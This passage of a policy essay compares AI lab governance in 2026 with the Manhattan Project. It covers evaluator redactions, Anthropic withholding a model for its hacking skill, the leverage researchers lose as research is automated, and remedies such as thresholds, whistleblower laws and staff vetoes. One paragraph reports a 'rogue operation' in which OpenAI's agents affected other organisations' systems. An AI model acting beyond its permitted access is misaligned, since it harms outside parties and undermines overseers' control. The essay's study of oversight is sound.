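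The redactions can still be heavy. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers how far they rested on the missing material. Anthropic's reason was that the details might help other developers go faster, which is plausible because the assessment was about methods for speeding up AI research. But without that evidence, readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

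Is this compartmentalization? The table sets both arrangements beside the rules of June 1943 for the Met Lab and Los Alamos.

| | Met Lab and Los Alamos, 1943 | Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may talk | People named in advance at each site | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with colleagues |
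| Off-limits subjects | Production reactors, military weapons, schedules | Anything outside the agreed scope, and Slack | Customer data, legal advice and other set categories |
| Publication | None | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material | METR's own assessments, with redactions |
| Can readers learn that something is missing? | No | Yes | Yes |

The list of approved employees resembles the list of 1943. But these rules apply to visitors, whereas Groves's rules kept the project's own workers from understanding what they were building. Most of the measures AI companies use to guard information are meant to keep it inside the company.

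Labs also restrict what their own staff can discuss. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that people developing one of OpenAI's models had to check that a colleague was inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared office space. Such rules could keep a safety researcher from learning about a model until it was nearly ready, just as the Met Lab's physicists did not learn the date of the test. There is no good evidence on how often this happens. The 1,171 signatures from July are evidence against a close comparison with 1943, because employees of rival companies found one another, agreed on a text and published it under their own names while the work was going on.

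A closer parallel may be a company's control over what investigators see after something has gone wrong. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) told OpenAI that the company may have limited the audit by METR and Redwood Research, and that the rogue operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. METR and Redwood called their own investigation brief. OpenAI has since reviewed its agents' activity over several months and notified other organisations whose systems the agents affected.

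### Who held back Mythos Preview

In the clearest recent case of a lab holding back a model, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at hacking. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in its ability to find them.

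Anthropic's leaders chose the restriction without a legal requirement or a prior public protest by staff. Under the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in 2024, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final judgement about such releases. The company gave the second post to Kaplan, who trained as a theoretical physicist. He therefore had a formal part in deciding when his organisation's work was ready for use, which nobody at the Met Lab or Los Alamos had in 1945. This fits Burja and Lerangis's claim that one must be the decision-maker, though Kaplan reached that position by helping to found the company, which few researchers can do.

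Other researchers presumably had influence through their ordinary work, as the engineers at Los Alamos did. Someone had to test what the model could do to software, and without such tests the leaders would have had little reason to hold it back. The findings also reached people who were willing to act on them. A wide release followed by a wave of computer break-ins would have hurt Anthropic badly, and the limited release earned it goodwill from companies that wanted to repair their software. The restriction was also short, since on 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

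The case shows that a company will delay a product when its own tests alarm its leaders and it can afford to wait, but we can't infer from it what researchers could have done if Amodei had wanted to sell the model in April.

### Does automation weaken the threat to quit?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research, which could make researchers easier to replace. The longer a company would be delayed in replacing its researchers, the more leverage they have when they threaten to resign. If OpenAI's staff had left in 2023, the company would have had little more than its name and some contracts. But if agents can run the experiments and write the software, a company that loses half its researchers can keep going with the other half, and agents don't take part in staff protests. The Met Lab's scientists had similarly little leverage by June 1945,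 because the bomb project could continue without them.

People still choose the research questions and check the results. As long as they do, each of them directs more work than before, so losing one senior researcher hurts the company more than it used to. A smaller group is also easier to organise than 700 people, but it is easier to pay off, and its members will tend to be the people the company trusts most.

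Another reply is that researchers can withhold more than their labour. What influence Coxon had came from his credibility as someone who had seen the work from the inside, and automation does not directly reduce that. But if fewer people work in the labs, fewer can speak from experience, and each would be easier to identify. A warning also can only persuade, whereas a walkout in 2023 would have stopped the work.

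Much depends on how fast the labs are automating their research, which is hard to know from outside. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both very uncertain how to interpret the evidence on AI's contribution to research at the company. If the trend continues, researchers' power to refuse will probably be greatest before most of the research is automated, which may also be when the dangers look least certain. By Belfield's account, the atomic scientists had a similar opportunity to set conditions and did not use it. AI researchers who want conditions would do well to ask for them while their employers still depend on their work.

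### Testing the remedies on 1945

People who worry about this have proposed several remedies. One way to judge them is to ask what each would have changed in 1945.

Thresholds set in advance would have helped most with timing. A threshold is a promise to stop, or at least to review a decision, if a certain thing happens. If Roosevelt had agreed in 1942 to reconsider using the bomb should Germany turn out not to have one, the Alsos mission's findings would have required him to do so in late 1944, before the Target Committee existed and while Bush and Conant were already proposing a demonstration. He might well have confirmed the plan, but somebody would have had to argue for using the bomb, whereas in fact the plan went ahead largely by default. The weakness of a threshold is that the organisation it is meant to restrain usually decides whether it has been crossed. In November, in its *Review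 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's own early warning threshold. Companies can also change their rules, and since April 2025 OpenAI's policy has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

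An outside evaluator might have given Truman the fact he lacked. Anyone comparing the late May minutes of the Target Committee and the Interim Committee would have seen that the committees disagreed about where the bomb should fall, but nobody had that job. The evaluator would have needed full access and a way to reach the President without going through Groves. On terms like OpenAI's, Groves would have chosen whom the evaluator could talk to and could have asked for the targets to be blacked out as confidential. Even so, a note telling Truman that something important was missing would have given him more information than he had.

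Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies, with a legal right to be there that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could withdraw. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The comparison with 1945 is awkward because the government was building the bomb itself. Only Congress could have sent inspectors who did not answer to Stimson or the President, and Congress learned nothing about the plans for the weapon from its brief visit to Oak Ridge.

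Whistleblower laws protect some AI researchers who report dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The European Union's AI Act extends an older directive on whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act, and a 2025 US Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would give similar protection nationwide.

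SB 53 may not have helped the three people OpenAI dismissed. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected disclosures, so an employee who gives METR too much information may have no protection. Lawmakers who want evaluators inside companies could fix this fairly easily by protecting what staff tell evaluators.

Such a law would have made the petitioners safer in 1945. Officers could not have stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, and Groves would have had reason to hesitate before collecting evidence against Szilard. But 70 people signed even without that protection, and the petition then stalled in Washington, so fear was not the main obstacle. A protected route to Congress might have mattered more. If a scientist could legally have told Representative Engel about the plans, the War Department would have had to explain itself to someone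 who had already threatened to hold up its funds, although it had spent most of them by then.

The last remedy, a formal veto for staff, is the strongest and the least predictable. Its effect in 1945 would have depended on who held it. Judging by the July poll, a majority vote at Chicago would probably have required some kind of demonstration first. If Los Alamos or the Scientific Panel had held the veto, the attack would probably have gone ahead as planned. The effect of a staff veto at AI companies is also hard to predict. OpenAI's employees would have used a vote in November 2023 to bring back Altman. Unlike the physicists, many AI researchers also own shares that rise in value when releases succeed.

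Szilard and his colleagues made their patent offer in 1939 and 1940, while the government still needed what they had, and they asked for seats rather than a veto. A researcher with a seat on a release committee would at least know what the company was planning and when. Bard's experience on the Interim Committee suggests that a single seat would be a modest gain.
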